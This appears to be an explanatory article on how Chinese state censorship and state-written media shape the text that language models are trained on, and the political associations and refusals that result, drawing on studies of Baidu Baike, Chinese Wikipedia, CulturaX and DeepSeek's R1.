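# Language models trained on state-censored text and the political views they absorb

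## How language models are trained and how states censor text

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek, learn from enormous collections of text. Much of this text comes from the internet, so what the models can write about politics depends partly on what people have been able to publish there. A state that blocks websites, deletes posts and dictates news coverage changes the text available for training, whether or not it intends to influence language models. Most research on this effect concerns China, which has an unusually extensive censorship system and whose companies build widely used models. Chinese rules also influence models directly by requiring these companies to restrict what their models answer. Both kinds of influence can produce similar answers, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how developers build models and how the censorship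 works.

### From text to chatbot

Given a stretch of text, a language model computes a probability for every piece that might come next. The pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words, and in Chinese usually one or a few characters. Training means running the model over real text and adjusting its internal numbers (its weights, or parameters) so that the token which actually came next gets a higher probability. For a text made of the tokens x₁ to xₙ, training tries to make this quantity small:

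−[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

Each p is the probability the model assigned to the true next token, given the tokens before it. A term is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero.

The formula does not measure whether the text is true. If a thousand articles call a policy a success, training raises the probability of "success" after the policy's name. An event that nobody wrote about adds no term to the formula. What a model learns therefore depends heavily on what is in the corpus, the body of text that developers use for training.

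The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides model development into stages. Developers first collect and clean the corpus, removing duplicates and material they consider harmful. In pretraining, the largest stage, the model works through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months and learns to predict the next token. The resulting base model can continue text but is not yet very good at answering questions. Given one question, it may produce five more, because lists of questions are common on the web.

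Post-training teaches the model how to answer. Developers train it on sample conversations, have people judge its answers, and adjust its weights towards the kind of answer those people preferred. At this stage the model also learns which requests to turn down, such as one for help building a weapon. A refusal is a reply that declines to answer, or no reply at all.

The developer then builds the model into a product, or system. GPT-5, for example, is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that adds a chat window, web access and other parts. Many systems include a service filter, which is separate software that checks questions and answers and blocks some of them without changing the model. Some developers publish the weights of their models so anyone can download and run them. People who run such an open-weight model on their own machines get all the effects of its pretraining and post-training,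 but not the developer's service filter.

### How the Chinese state controls text

The Chinese government leaves much of its censorship to private companies. *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) reported that a single website might employ up to 1,000 censors, and that the authorities could fine or close a site that failed to comply. It also reported that there were another 20,000 to 50,000 internet police and monitors.

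The political scientist Margaret Roberts, one of the three, later supplied the terms that much of this field uses. Roberts (2017), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, sorted the state's methods into fear, friction and flooding. These categories describe effects on people who read and write, and the methods affect a corpus a little differently.

Fear covers threats and punishment that lead people to censor themselves. Chinese law forbids, among much else, text that harms the interest of the nation or spreads rumours, which is broad enough that it can apply to almost anyone. Roberts testified that in practice the state uses the law selectively, against journalists, activists, academics and people with large followings online. These are also the people most likely to write an informed account of a sensitive event. Researchers cannot count what they decide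 not to write, so nobody can say how much text a corpus has lost to self-censorship.

Friction makes information harder to reach without blocking it completely. The best-known example is the Great Firewall, which blocks selected foreign websites for users in mainland China. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) dates its block on all of Chinese-language Wikipedia to 19 May 2015. Users can get round the firewall with a virtual private network (VPN), but this takes time and money, and surveys that Roberts cited found that only 3 to 5% of urban residents used one. Keyword blocking, which stops posts that contain banned words, is another form of friction. Users evade it with substitutes such as "river crab", which in Chinese sounds like the word for "harmony" in an official slogan. Companies also delete posts after publication, and some review text beforehand, as the online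 encyclopedia Baidu Baike does with every edit.

A patient reader can get around most of this censorship, but its effect on a training corpus depends on the method. The firewall leaves foreign text intact, so a developer who gathers text outside China can still collect it. Deletion is more damaging because it can remove text before a developer collects it. When King and colleagues followed posts about a subway crash in Shanghai and the fall of the politician Bo Xilai, they found that most deletions came within 24 hours of posting. A program that gathers web pages a week later will find almost none of the deleted posts unless somebody copied them elsewhere. At that time, people did most of the deleting by hand. In Asia Experts Forum's *Molly Roberts on Censored*, an interview about her later book, Roberts described more automatic methods, such as a check that can stop an image from being delivered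 on the messaging app WeChat.

Flooding adds text. Officials instruct newspapers to coordinate their articles around major meetings and sensitive dates, and government workers post under false names. Roberts and two colleagues estimated that these workers produce about 448 million posts a year, which praise the government and distract from bad news. News that the state scripts or curates is called state-coordinated media, wherever it is republished. A reader who recognises it can discount it, but training counts an official article like any other text unless the developer removes it or gives it less weight.

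Censored text is what remains after all this blocking, deletion, review and self-censorship. It probably contains more than praise, and the main evidence for this is the 2013 study. King and colleagues built a system that downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese social media sites during the first half of 2011, before the censors could reach them. They checked the posts repeatedly and found that about 13% had been deleted. They then examined 87 sudden bursts of discussion across 85 topics and identified the event behind each. Where the event involved protest, crowds or people with a record of organising them, the share of deleted posts was on average 27 percentage points higher inside the burst than outside it. But the share was 1 point lower inside bursts about government policy and 4 points lower inside bursts about other news.

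Whether a post criticised or supported the government made no measurable difference to its chance of being deleted. The researchers examined three events with potential for collective action: the arrest of the artist Ai Weiwei, protests in Inner Mongolia and bombings in the city of Fuzhou. Censors removed about 80% of the posts on these events, critical and supportive alike. They removed about 10% of posts on the one-child policy, corruption and food prices, again of both kinds. One heavily censored burst of posts concerned a rumour that iodised salt protects against radiation, which set off panic buying after the Fukushima nuclear accident and had nothing to do with the state. A blog post that accused the Communist Party of breaking its promise of democratic government, and that mentioned Tiananmen, stayed online. The two exceptions to this pattern were pornography and criticism of the censors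 themselves, which were deleted at a high rate all the time.

The study could only follow posts that had appeared, so it missed self-censorship and keyword blocking, and the researchers thought the discussions they could not see were probably the ones of most interest to the government. Its data are also from 2011. Xi Jinping, who took power the following year, has expanded and tightened the censorship laws, according to Roberts's testimony, so censors may not have shown the same tolerance in later years. Still, the result suggests that complaints about officials survive fairly well in censored text, while accounts of protest do not. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) draws much the same inference, that material on collective action is largely absent from the Chinese text developers use for training and that this leaves gaps in models'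 knowledge.

### Three routes to a model's answer

State influence can enter through a model's training text, its developer's post-training, or the filter around the service. The question of what happened in Beijing on 4 June 1989 shows how the results differ. During the night of 3 June and the next morning, soldiers with tanks and rifles forced their way into the city centre to end weeks of student-led protest in Tiananmen Square. They killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands. The protests are taboo in mainland China and the state censors them online, as Global Voices' *‘Let’s talk about something else’* (2025) noted.

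If a developer trained a model only on text that mainland readers can easily reach, the training data would contain little about that night. Yang and Roberts report that Baidu Baike has no page on the "June 4th Incident", and that the site returned an error when they tried to create one on the "June Fourth Movement". Asked the question, the model might give a harmless fact about the date, invent an event, or repeat the official formula, which calls the events of 1989 a "political disturbance". Rewording the question would not help, because the model never learned the facts. The text route can thus leave gaps in a model's knowledge where the state has removed text, and tilt its answers where the state's own text fills the space. A tilt that comes from training on censored text is called censorship bias. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*,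 produced a tilt experimentally by giving an open-weight model extra pretraining on Chinese state-coordinated media, which made its answers more favourable to the Chinese government.

A complete gap is an extreme case, since large corpora usually mix text from many countries. A developer may also remove sensitive text from the corpus, because Chinese rules hold companies responsible for their training data. The resulting gap in the model would look the same, but it would come from the company's compliance rather than from censorship of the Chinese internet.

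Post-training can change the answer even when the corpus is full of accounts of the killings. The developer might include sample conversations in which the reply to a question about 1989 is an apology, or give low scores to every answer that mentions soldiers. The model then learns to refuse or to reframe, which means replacing or omitting the sensitive matter, often in official language. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from R1, an open-weight model by the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but when the researchers asked a downloaded copy to discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, it skipped the reasoning and replied that it could not answer. The copy ran outside DeepSeek's service, so the refusal must have come from the weights.

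A refusal alone does not prove that the model has the knowledge, but R1 behaved differently inside DeepSeek's own product, which is separate evidence that it does. Fortune (2025) reported that when asked there about the landmark's historical significance, R1 began to type out information about the massacre. The text then vanished and a stock line replaced it: "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else." The model had produced at least part of an answer and the service withdrew it, which is typical of a filter. Fortune found the censorship far less consistent in smaller versions of R1 that ran outside the service hosted in China.

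Answers still disappear in this way. In November 2026, for *The answers that disappear* (2026), AIthropology Lab asked nine models, four of them Chinese, about feminism in China and twice saw text appear and then vanish. In one case, DeepSeek had searched the web, opened five pages, including reports on closed accounts, and begun to summarise them before its text vanished. A filter can also remove more than one answer. Pan and Xu describe prompts that led Ernie Bot, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, to suggest a change of topic, after which the service erased the whole earlier conversation from the user's history.

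Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* that a filter affects only the provider's own service, whereas a restriction in the model's weights carries over to every downloaded copy and every product built on one. Gaps and slants from the training corpus spread the same way, because they are also in the weights.

The three routes are harder to separate in practice than in this example. Pan and Xu note that the people who judge answers during post-training may themselves have grown up with censored media, so text that the state shaped can influence that stage too. A filter that stops a question before it reaches the model gives the user a short apology, just as a trained refusal does. Press descriptions rarely show which route is responsible. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* describes Qwen, a family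 of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, as having "no memory of Tiananmen Square", but a model that lacked the knowledge and a model that had learned to refuse would give users the same impression. To tell these apart, a researcher needs to compare the base model, the finished model and the public service, and for many commercial chatbots only the service is open to outsiders.

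## How censorship changes the text that models learn from

A state can change a corpus by removing text or adding it. Either can make the corpus more favourable to the government, and doing both has a larger effect than doing either alone.

Suppose people write 1,000 documents about an event, 900 critical of the government's actions and 100 approving, so the approving share is 10%. Censors then delete 800 of the critical documents. That leaves 100 of each kind, and the approving share rises to 50% although nobody has written any new praise. If the state then places 500 scripted, approving articles in the press, 600 of the 700 documents are approving, or 86%.

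| Invented example | Critical | Approving | Total | Approving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before censorship | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| After deletion of 800 critical documents | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| After addition of 500 scripted articles | 100 | 600 | 700 | 86% |
| Addition without any deletion | 900 | 600 | 1,500 | 40% |

Suppose a corpus contains *a* approving documents and *c* critical ones. If the state deletes a fraction *d* of the critical documents and adds *m* approving ones of its own, the approving share becomes (*a* + *m*) / [*a* + *m* + (1 − *d*)*c*].

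The share matters because training pushes a model to match it. Suppose a very simple model only predicts whether the next document about the event will approve or criticise, and gives approval the probability p. Its training loss over the whole corpus is −[a log p + c log(1 − p)], where a and c are now the numbers of approving and critical documents left in the corpus. This is smallest when p = a/(a + c), which is the approving share. In the example, censorship would move this value of p from 10% to 86%. The overall share is only a rough guide to what a real language model will write, because a real model takes the surrounding text into account and can learn that official newspapers and private blogs describe the same event differently.

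Chinese censors also do not always choose what to delete by the opinion it expresses. If they deleted 80% of both kinds of document, as King and colleagues found for some events, 180 critical and 20 approving documents would remain, and the approving share would still be 10%. But adding the same 500 scripted articles would then raise that share to 74%, compared with 40% if the censors had deleted nothing. Deletion that ignores opinion can therefore still help the government, because official text makes up more of what remains.

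### A censored encyclopedia and a blocked one

Researchers can't count deleted text directly, so they often look for deletions by comparing a censored source with an uncensored one. Yang and Roberts compared Baidu Baike, an encyclopedia owned by the search company Baidu, with Chinese Wikipedia. Volunteers write most of both encyclopedias, which cover a very wide range of subjects, and developers have used both to train language software.

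Edits to Chinese Wikipedia appear immediately, and editors can stay anonymous. Baidu Baike reviews every edit before publishing it and requires editors to register their real names. On sensitive pages, such as those on national leaders, other political figures and the military, it accepts only government media as sources, including the news agency Xinhua and the Communist Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*. This sourcing rule both keeps out independent accounts and fills the pages with the official one.

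Some topics have no page at all. Besides the "June 4th Incident", Yang and Roberts list the Democracy Wall, where people in Beijing put up political posters in the late 1970s, and the activist Chen Guangcheng. Wu'erkaixi, a student leader in the 1989 protests, has no page either, and the site returned an error when they tried to create one. They add that without an internal list, nobody can know how many of the missing pages result directly from government censorship.

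*Who's the Boss?* (2013), an earlier project by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, had the same difficulty on a larger scale. The researchers looked up 5,143 titles and keywords in Chinese Wikipedia, Baidu Baike and Hudong, another encyclopedia run from mainland China. Some of the keywords were popular ones, and others came from lists of blocked pages and search terms. Baidu Baike had a suitable entry for about 3,600 of the 5,143.

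Where an entry did exist, its length could still hint at censorship. Baidu Baike's article on the artist Ai Weiwei had 2,000 characters and Chinese Wikipedia's had more than 20,000, even though Baidu Baike's articles in the sample were longer on average (12,679 characters against 8,174). Baidu Baike and Hudong also locked some pages against editing. Wikipedia does this too, usually to stop vandalism, but it publishes a list of the locked pages, and the researchers could not find one for Baidu Baike or Hudong. People who tried to edit some of the locked pages on Hudong got the message "You are not allowed to edit sensitive entries".

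Citizen Lab warned against treating every gap as state censorship. Most of Chinese Wikipedia's editors live outside the mainland, especially in Taiwan and Hong Kong, and may write at length about subjects that interest mainland readers less. The company may also have dropped a subject out of caution, or volunteers may have chosen not to write about it. A gap affects a model trained on the encyclopedia in the same way whatever its cause, but anyone estimating how much of the gap the state caused has to consider these other explanations.

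China's firewall can also reduce the supply of uncensored Chinese text, such as Chinese Wikipedia, without deleting any of it. China blocked Chinese Wikipedia intermittently from its early years, has blocked all of it since May 2015, and later blocked every other language edition. Yang and Roberts cite an estimate that the site lost around 3 million page views a day because of the 2015 block. They also cite research by Zhang and Zhu on an earlier block, in 2005, which found that contributions fell both among mainland users and among people who could still reach the site, who had less reason to write once much of their audience had gone.

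In 2019, Baidu Baike had 16 million entries, 16 times as many as Chinese Wikipedia. It passed 30 million in 2025, while Chinese Wikipedia had about 1.57 million articles in late 2026, so the ratio has grown to roughly 19 to 1. Censorship probably explains only part of this gap. Citizen Lab thought Baidu's dominance of search in China might have helped its encyclopedia more than the blocking of Wikipedia did. Baidu Baike also has many entries on subjects that Wikipedia's editors would consider too minor. Chinese Wikipedia has kept growing despite the block, from roughly 700,000 articles in 2013.

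Whatever its cause, the difference in size gives developers a reason to prefer the censored source. Yang and Roberts noted in 2021 that researchers were increasingly training Chinese language software on Baidu Baike, and that word embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for words) trained on it did better on some tasks. They also found that those embeddings had different political associations from ones trained on Wikipedia. In February 2026 Baidu launched BaiduWiki, an international edition of the encyclopedia in English, Japanese, French, Spanish and Russian. It opened with more than a million articles that Baidu had translated from Chinese with the help of AI. Developers who collect no Chinese text may now pick up articles written under Baidu Baike's rules.

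### Scripted news on ordinary websites

Added text is easier to study than deleted text, because a researcher who has the original can search for copies. Waight and colleagues did this in the first of their paper's six studies, starting with two collections of state-coordinated media. The first contained 530,694 newspaper articles that some of the researchers had traced, in earlier work, to scripts written by the central government. These came from about 10 million articles that party and commercial newspapers published between 2012 and 2022. The second contained 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought and carries approved news. Alibaba built the app, reportedly with the party's Publicity Department. After the researchers removed duplicates and cleaned the text, the two collections had about 622,000 articles in total.

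They then searched for this writing in CulturaX, an open collection of training text in 167 languages. CulturaX comes from Common Crawl, an archive of more than 250 billion web pages that many developers use as a source of training text. Its Chinese part contains about 189 million web pages. CulturaX's creators had already cleaned the text and removed duplicates, so few exact reprints of scripted articles should have remained.

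The project's page *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* describes how software matches documents. It first divides the Chinese text into words, since written Chinese has no spaces between them, and then lists every run of five consecutive words. An eight-word sentence contains four such runs. Independent writers seldom choose the same five words in the same order, so if two documents share many runs, one was probably copied from the other, or both from a third text.

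To put a number on the overlap, the researchers treated the runs in each document as a vector, a list with one number for every possible run. For two documents with vectors A and B, the cosine similarity is:

cos(A, B) = (A · B) / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

The numerator grows as the documents share more runs, and the denominator corrects for the documents' lengths. The result is 0 when they share no runs and 1 when they contain the same runs in the same proportions. If neither document repeats a run, the formula reduces to the number of shared runs divided by √(n₁n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs in the two documents.

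The researchers counted a web page as a match if it scored at least 0.2 against any article in either collection. Two texts of 100 runs each reach that score when they share 20 runs. So does a web page of 2,500 runs that contains a complete copy of a 100-run article, because 100/√(100 × 2,500) = 0.2. The same copy in a longer page would not be counted. The cut-off has to be fairly low because web pages also contain advertisements and other material, which lower the score of even a perfect copy.

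To check the cut-off, two research assistants read a sample of pairs, each a web page and a scripted article, and judged whether the shared wording came from copying. Among pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, the lowest scores that count as matches, one assistant saw copying in 85.6% and the other in 94.8%. A small share of the matches may therefore be coincidence or stock phrases. The assistants also found that most matched pages were not reprints. Many combined several pieces of content on different subjects, and only some passages overlapped with the state's text.

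Matches were found in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX and about five documents for every article in the two collections. The rate was much higher for documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on the keyword. The highest rate was for plenums of the party's Central Committee, where its leadership announces major decisions. Documents that mentioned football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

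These percentages do not correspond to the approving share in the invented example, because they can include pages that quote an official announcement to criticise it, and they miss pages that praise the government in their own words. Plenums also produce a great deal of official prose, so high overlap is likely even in fairly neutral reporting on them. The figures do show that state-written phrasing is concentrated in the political part of the corpus. A developer who looked only at the corpus-wide average of 1.64% would underestimate how much of the training text about Chinese politics contains such phrasing.

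For comparison, Waight and colleagues counted the documents whose web addresses belonged to Chinese Wikipedia. These made up only 0.04% of the total, so matches to state-coordinated media were about 41 times as numerous. The matches were also 16 times as numerous as pages from Baidu, whose sites include Baidu Baike. The figure of 41 somewhat overstates the difference, because it compares passages copied anywhere on the web with pages from one site. The removal of duplicates may also have deleted Wikipedia pages whose text appeared elsewhere. For a fairer test, the researchers used the same method to match the text of 745,640 Wikipedia articles to CulturaX. The match rate was 0.13%, so state-coordinated media still had about 12 times as many matches, from a collection of similar size.

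Most of the matched text came from unofficial sites. Waight and colleagues searched the addresses of the matched pages for government domains and 3,383 mainland news sites. These accounted for 12.2% of the matches, compared with 7.64% of all Chinese documents in CulturaX. The site with the most matches belongs to the party's Beijing committee, and Xinhua's came second, but the top ten also include the sites of a biotechnology company and a machinery manufacturer, and a fiction-reading site. Together, the ten supplied only about 21,000 of the 3.1 million matches.

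The researchers say their list probably missed some official sites, so the share may be higher than 12%. They consider two explanations for the rest: Common Crawl collects pages from outlets that have to carry the scripts, and standard official phrases spread across the Chinese internet without anyone ordering each copy. The second is probably more common. A developer who excluded every known government and news site would still keep most of the matched text.

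The 1.64% figure is a reasonable estimate of how many pages contain wording from the researchers' two collections, but a poor estimate of how much text in CulturaX the state has shaped. The collections cover only a fraction of what the state writes or influences. When the researchers compared a 5% sample of CulturaX with more than 7 million Xinhua articles and nearly 90,000 transcripts of the state broadcaster's evening news, they found the same pattern across keywords but higher rates. The figure can also overstate the state's influence, because a long page can count as a match when it borrows only a few sentences.

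Financial pressure on independent newspapers may widen the imbalance. Waight and colleagues point out that state-owned outlets have escaped much of this pressure and often leave their articles free to read. Independent publishers increasingly put their work behind paywalls, and some, such as the *New York Times*, have sued to keep it out of training data. A developer who relies on free text will therefore tend to collect more of the state's version and less of the reporting that might contradict it.

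### What open corpora reveal about commercial models

CulturaX is open, so other researchers can repeat the search. The companies behind the best-known chatbots do not publish their training data, so the link to their models has to be inferred. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-3, an early model, on Common Crawl, and that Meta used it for its Llama models. For the later models tested in the paper, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic said only that they had used publicly available data, which probably includes Common Crawl. Google also has its own copy of much of the web because it runs a search engine.

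Ahmed and colleagues then searched Common Crawl for 326 domains of Chinese government bodies and state media, and found content from 325 of them. They tested only for presence, so a domain with one archived page counts the same as a domain with a million. Common Crawl is a standard source of training text, and developers who use it will collect official Chinese text by default and would have to filter it out.

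Open corpora can give a fair picture of what text is available to everyone and which subjects contain the most state-written text. They cannot show how a particular company chose its training data. It may have filtered out low-quality pages, bought licensed books and newspapers, or repeated some sources and thinned out others. It may also have used very little Chinese. If Chinese made up 1% of a model's corpus (another invented figure) and otherwise resembled the Chinese text in CulturaX, the matched pages would be about one document in 6,000. Even then, almost a quarter of the model's Chinese documents about party plenums would contain the state's phrasing. CulturaX also has no web text newer than early 2023, and companies have since trained their models on later text, in which the proportions may be different.

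Researchers also can't use any of these counts to find out what censors removed before Common Crawl's software reached the page. In the invented example, an open corpus contains the 500 scripted articles but no trace of the 800 deleted documents. For the added text, at least, researchers can also test the commercial models directly, and Waight and colleagues found that several could complete distinctive phrases from Chinese state media.

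## Word associations learned from Baidu Baike and from Chinese Wikipedia

Yang and Roberts tested whether a program trained on a censored encyclopedia learns different associations from one trained on an uncensored encyclopedia. They used word embeddings, which are much simpler than chatbots. A researcher can compare an embedding trained on Baidu Baike with one trained by the same method on Chinese Wikipedia, measuring whether "democracy" lies closer to "stability" or to "chaos" in each. Embeddings have no post-training or service filter, so these can't explain a difference between the two.

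### How Word2Vec places words

The embeddings came from Word2Vec, a program that learns about a word from the words around it. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, describe its skip-gram version. The program moves through a text one word at a time and tries to predict the neighbours of each word. For a text of words w₁ to w_T, and a window of c words on either side, training tries to make this average as large as possible:

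(1/T) Σₜ Σⱼ log p(wₜ₊ⱼ | wₜ), where j runs from −c to c and skips 0

The probability p depends on the dot product of two vectors, one for the word in the middle and one for its neighbour. Computing p exactly requires going through the whole vocabulary at every step, so Word2Vec can use a shortcut called negative sampling. When "democracy" and "election" appear together in the text, the program adjusts their vectors to increase their dot product. It also draws a few words at random and reduces the dot product of "democracy" with each of them.

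With enough training text, words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. "Purse" and "handbag" have similar vectors because writers use them in the same kinds of sentence. If one encyclopedia mostly mentions protests alongside riots and arrests, and another mentions them alongside rights and petitions, "protest" will be close to different words in the two embeddings. Each word has a single vector that combines all its uses in the corpus.

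Yang and Roberts used existing embeddings from *Analogical Reasoning on Chinese Morphological and Semantic Relations* (2018). For that paper, Li, Zhao and colleagues trained Word2Vec with the same settings on several Chinese corpora to see how well each embedding solved analogies. They converted traditional characters, the standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong, to the simplified ones used on the mainland. Each word that appeared at least 50 times got a vector of 300 numbers. The Baidu Baike corpus had 745 million tokens and the Wikipedia corpus 223 million. A third embedding, trained on 668 million tokens from about seventy years of the *People's Daily*, served as an example of undisguised state text.

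### The association test

The test comes from research on prejudice. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) adapted a psychological experiment that times how fast people pair words. People are quicker to pair flowers with pleasant words, and insects with unpleasant ones, than the other way round. They replaced reaction time with cosine similarity, the measure that Waight and colleagues later used to match documents. For word vectors, cosine similarity can be negative, down to −1 when two vectors point in opposite directions. In an English embedding trained on web text, flower names were closer than insect names to the pleasant words, much as in the human experiment.

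The original test compares two groups of words, such as flowers and insects, within one embedding. Yang and Roberts compared the same words, from ten political categories, across two embeddings. They expected Baidu Baike to be less favourable than Wikipedia to freedom, democracy, elections, collective action and people the Communist Party denounces. They expected it to be more favourable to social control, surveillance, the party, historical events involving the party, and people the party praises.

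The words being judged are called target words. For most categories, three native Chinese speakers agreed on one representative word before the analysis. The researchers listed the 50 words closest to it in each encyclopedia's embedding and kept the synonyms and narrower terms among these 100. They dropped words tied to one setting, such as the name of Japan's parliament. For denounced people and historical events, they used the names. This gave the researchers less freedom to pick words that would produce the expected answer, although people still decided which of the 100 to keep.

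The study used two sets of attribute words to define the positive and negative ends of the scale. The first set follows the themes of Chinese propaganda, with synonyms of stability and prosperity as the positive words and synonyms of chaos, decline and instability as the negative ones. The second set contains general evaluative words from a published Chinese sentiment dictionary. A concept could score negatively on the first set and positively on the second if a text describes it as good but tending to cause disorder.

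Yang and Roberts standardised the two embeddings before comparing them. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors from the origin, and Word2Vec may place the whole cloud of words nearer the origin in one embedding than in another. For example, two words at (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0. If both move five units in each direction, to (6, 5) and (5, 6), the distance between them stays the same but their cosine rises to 0.98. For each of the 300 dimensions, Yang and Roberts subtracted the mean and divided by the standard deviation, which centres both clouds on the origin and gives them the same spread. They also kept only words that had a vector in both embeddings, which removed six target words from the comparison of the two encyclopedias.

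For a target word t, a set A of positive words and a set B of negative words, the score is:

s(t, A, B) = (mean cosine of t with the words in A) − (mean cosine of t with the words in B)

A positive score means that t lies closer to the positive words. The cosines below are invented.

| "Democracy" (invented cosines) | Stability | Prosperity | Chaos | Decline | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Wikipedia | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.28 − 0.08 = 0.20 |
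| Baidu Baike | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.20 − 0.14 = 0.06 |

Both embeddings put "democracy" nearer to the positive words here, but Baidu Baike does so less strongly. The effect size extends this comparison to a whole category:

effect size = (mean score in Baidu Baike − mean score in Wikipedia) / (standard deviation of all the scores)

Suppose the category has two more words, which score 0.12 and 0.04 in Wikipedia and 0.08 and −0.02 in Baidu Baike. The mean is then 0.12 for Wikipedia and 0.04 for Baidu Baike. The standard deviation of the six scores is 0.068, so the effect size is −0.08/0.068, or about −1.2. A negative effect size means Baidu Baike is less favourable. By the usual convention, a size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

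A permutation test estimates how easily chance could produce such a gap. It shuffles the scores between the two encyclopedias and counts how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one. There are 20 ways to split six scores into two groups of three. In three of these, including the real one, Baidu Baike's mean is at least 0.08 below Wikipedia's, which gives a p-value of 3/20, or 0.15. So when a category has only a few words, even an effect that counts as large can be consistent with chance.

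In these tests, unlike in a psychology experiment, the "subjects" are words rather than people, as Caliskan-Islam and colleagues stress about their own results. A low p-value therefore suggests that the gap is consistent across the chosen words, but it doesn't show that Word2Vec would produce the same gap if someone trained it again or used another sample of articles.

### What the two encyclopedias taught

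The clearest difference was that Baidu Baike's embedding was much more favourable to the Communist Party than Chinese Wikipedia's, with an effect size of +1.05 for the propaganda words and +1.39 for the evaluative words. Baidu Baike's embedding was less favourable to democracy and collective action, as Yang and Roberts had predicted.

Freedom fitted the prediction on only one scale, with an effect size of −0.62 for the propaganda words and +0.06 for the evaluative ones. It was more closely associated with disorder and decline in Baidu Baike than in Wikipedia, but its general associations were about equally positive in both. This may be because freedom is both a political demand and an approved value, which the party includes in its official list of "core socialist values". Because the result for freedom depends on the choice of attribute words, it is weaker than the result for the party,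 which holds on both scales.

The results for denounced people, mostly dissidents and activists, are the clearest exception to the expectation that a censored encyclopedia would associate such people with negative words. Compared with Wikipedia, Baidu Baike was less favourable to them on one set of attribute words and more favourable on the other. Yang and Roberts think that Baidu Baike contains too little text about these people for Word2Vec to learn a strong association. They used Google to count the pages on each site that linked to each of 18 such people. Wikipedia had more links for two thirds of them, despite being a much smaller site.

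The explanation is plausible because a vector learned from a few dozen mentions depends heavily on those particular mentions. It would be stronger if the researchers had counted how often each name occurs in the training text, since Google's counts of web pages are only a rough substitute. If it is right, a program trained on text that denigrates a state's opponents will learn to associate their names with crime or treason, while deleting mentions of them leaves the program with almost nothing to learn from, so their names get vague or erratic vectors.

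The association test can underestimate censorship. If censors removed a name so thoroughly that it appeared fewer than 50 times, Baidu Baike's embedding would have no vector for it, and the comparison would exclude it because it uses only words found in both embeddings. A weak or missing association with negative words is therefore poor evidence that a corpus treats a dissident fairly.

### From word vectors to headlines

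Odd word associations can cause harm once developers build embeddings into larger programs. Yang and Roberts studied a program that labels news headlines as positive or negative, a task that matters for news feeds and for analysts who trade on the news. They tested whether changing only the encyclopedia used to train the embeddings would change the labels.

For training, the researchers drew 5,000 headlines at random from TNEWS, a standard collection of Chinese headlines on general subjects, and labelled each by hand as positive, negative or neutral. The test headlines were far more political and included ones about elections, protests and the party. To collect them, the researchers searched Google News in July and August 2020 for 182 target words and took up to 100 headlines for each. They labelled the resulting 12,669 headlines by the same rules.

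The researchers represented each headline as the average of its words' vectors, using the Baidu Baike, Wikipedia and *People's Daily* embeddings in turn. They trained three kinds of classifier on each version, namely Naive Bayes and a support vector machine, which are older statistical methods, and TextCNN, a small neural network. All nine models learned from the same human labels, so any disagreement about a headline between a Baidu Baike model and a Wikipedia model of the same kind had to come from the word vectors or, for TextCNN, from some randomness in training. The researchers reduced that randomness by running TextCNN ten times.

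Overall accuracy was nearly the same with either encyclopedia's vectors, though slightly higher with Baidu Baike's, so a developer comparing accuracy alone would find them almost interchangeable. With all three labels in use, the Naive Bayes models classified 56.4% of the test headlines correctly with Baidu Baike's vectors and 55.6% with Wikipedia's. The support vector machines scored 55.5% and 55.3%, and TextCNN scored 61.7% and 60.9%. None of these scores is very good, since labeling every headline positive would have been correct about 42% of the time.

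The Naive Bayes models for Wikipedia and Baidu Baike labelled some headlines differently. In one headline, Taiwan's president Tsai Ing-wen hoped that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan does. The human labeller and Wikipedia's model labelled it positive, but Baidu Baike's model labelled it negative. In another, the commander of China's garrison in Hong Kong took a hard line on keeping order, which the human labelled negative and Baidu Baike's model labelled positive. Wikipedia's model also made mistakes. It gave a positive label to a headline that asked whether freedom was to blame for "cancel culture" in the West, which the human and Baidu Baike's model both labelled negative.

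Yang and Roberts measured the lean on each topic by subtracting the human label from each model's label and comparing the errors in a regression that gave every headline its own constant. Because both models labeled the same headlines, the human label cancels out, and the coefficient is the average of Baidu Baike's label minus Wikipedia's. It shows which model is more positive but not which is more accurate. Yang and Roberts left neutral headlines out of the main analysis because they found those labels noisy and had little training data for a third class. In that analysis, the models differed significantly on most topics, including freedom, democracy, elections, collective action and the party.

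The appendix repeats the analysis with neutral headlines included, and the results are weaker. A positive number in the table means the Baidu Baike model gave the more positive labels, and † marks a p-value below 0.05.

| Topic of headline | Naive Bayes | Support vector machine | TextCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.11† | −0.06† | −0.03 |
| Democracy | −0.08† | −0.04† | −0.02 |
| Elections | −0.09† | 0.00 | −0.01 |
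| Collective action | −0.10† | −0.06† | 0.00 |
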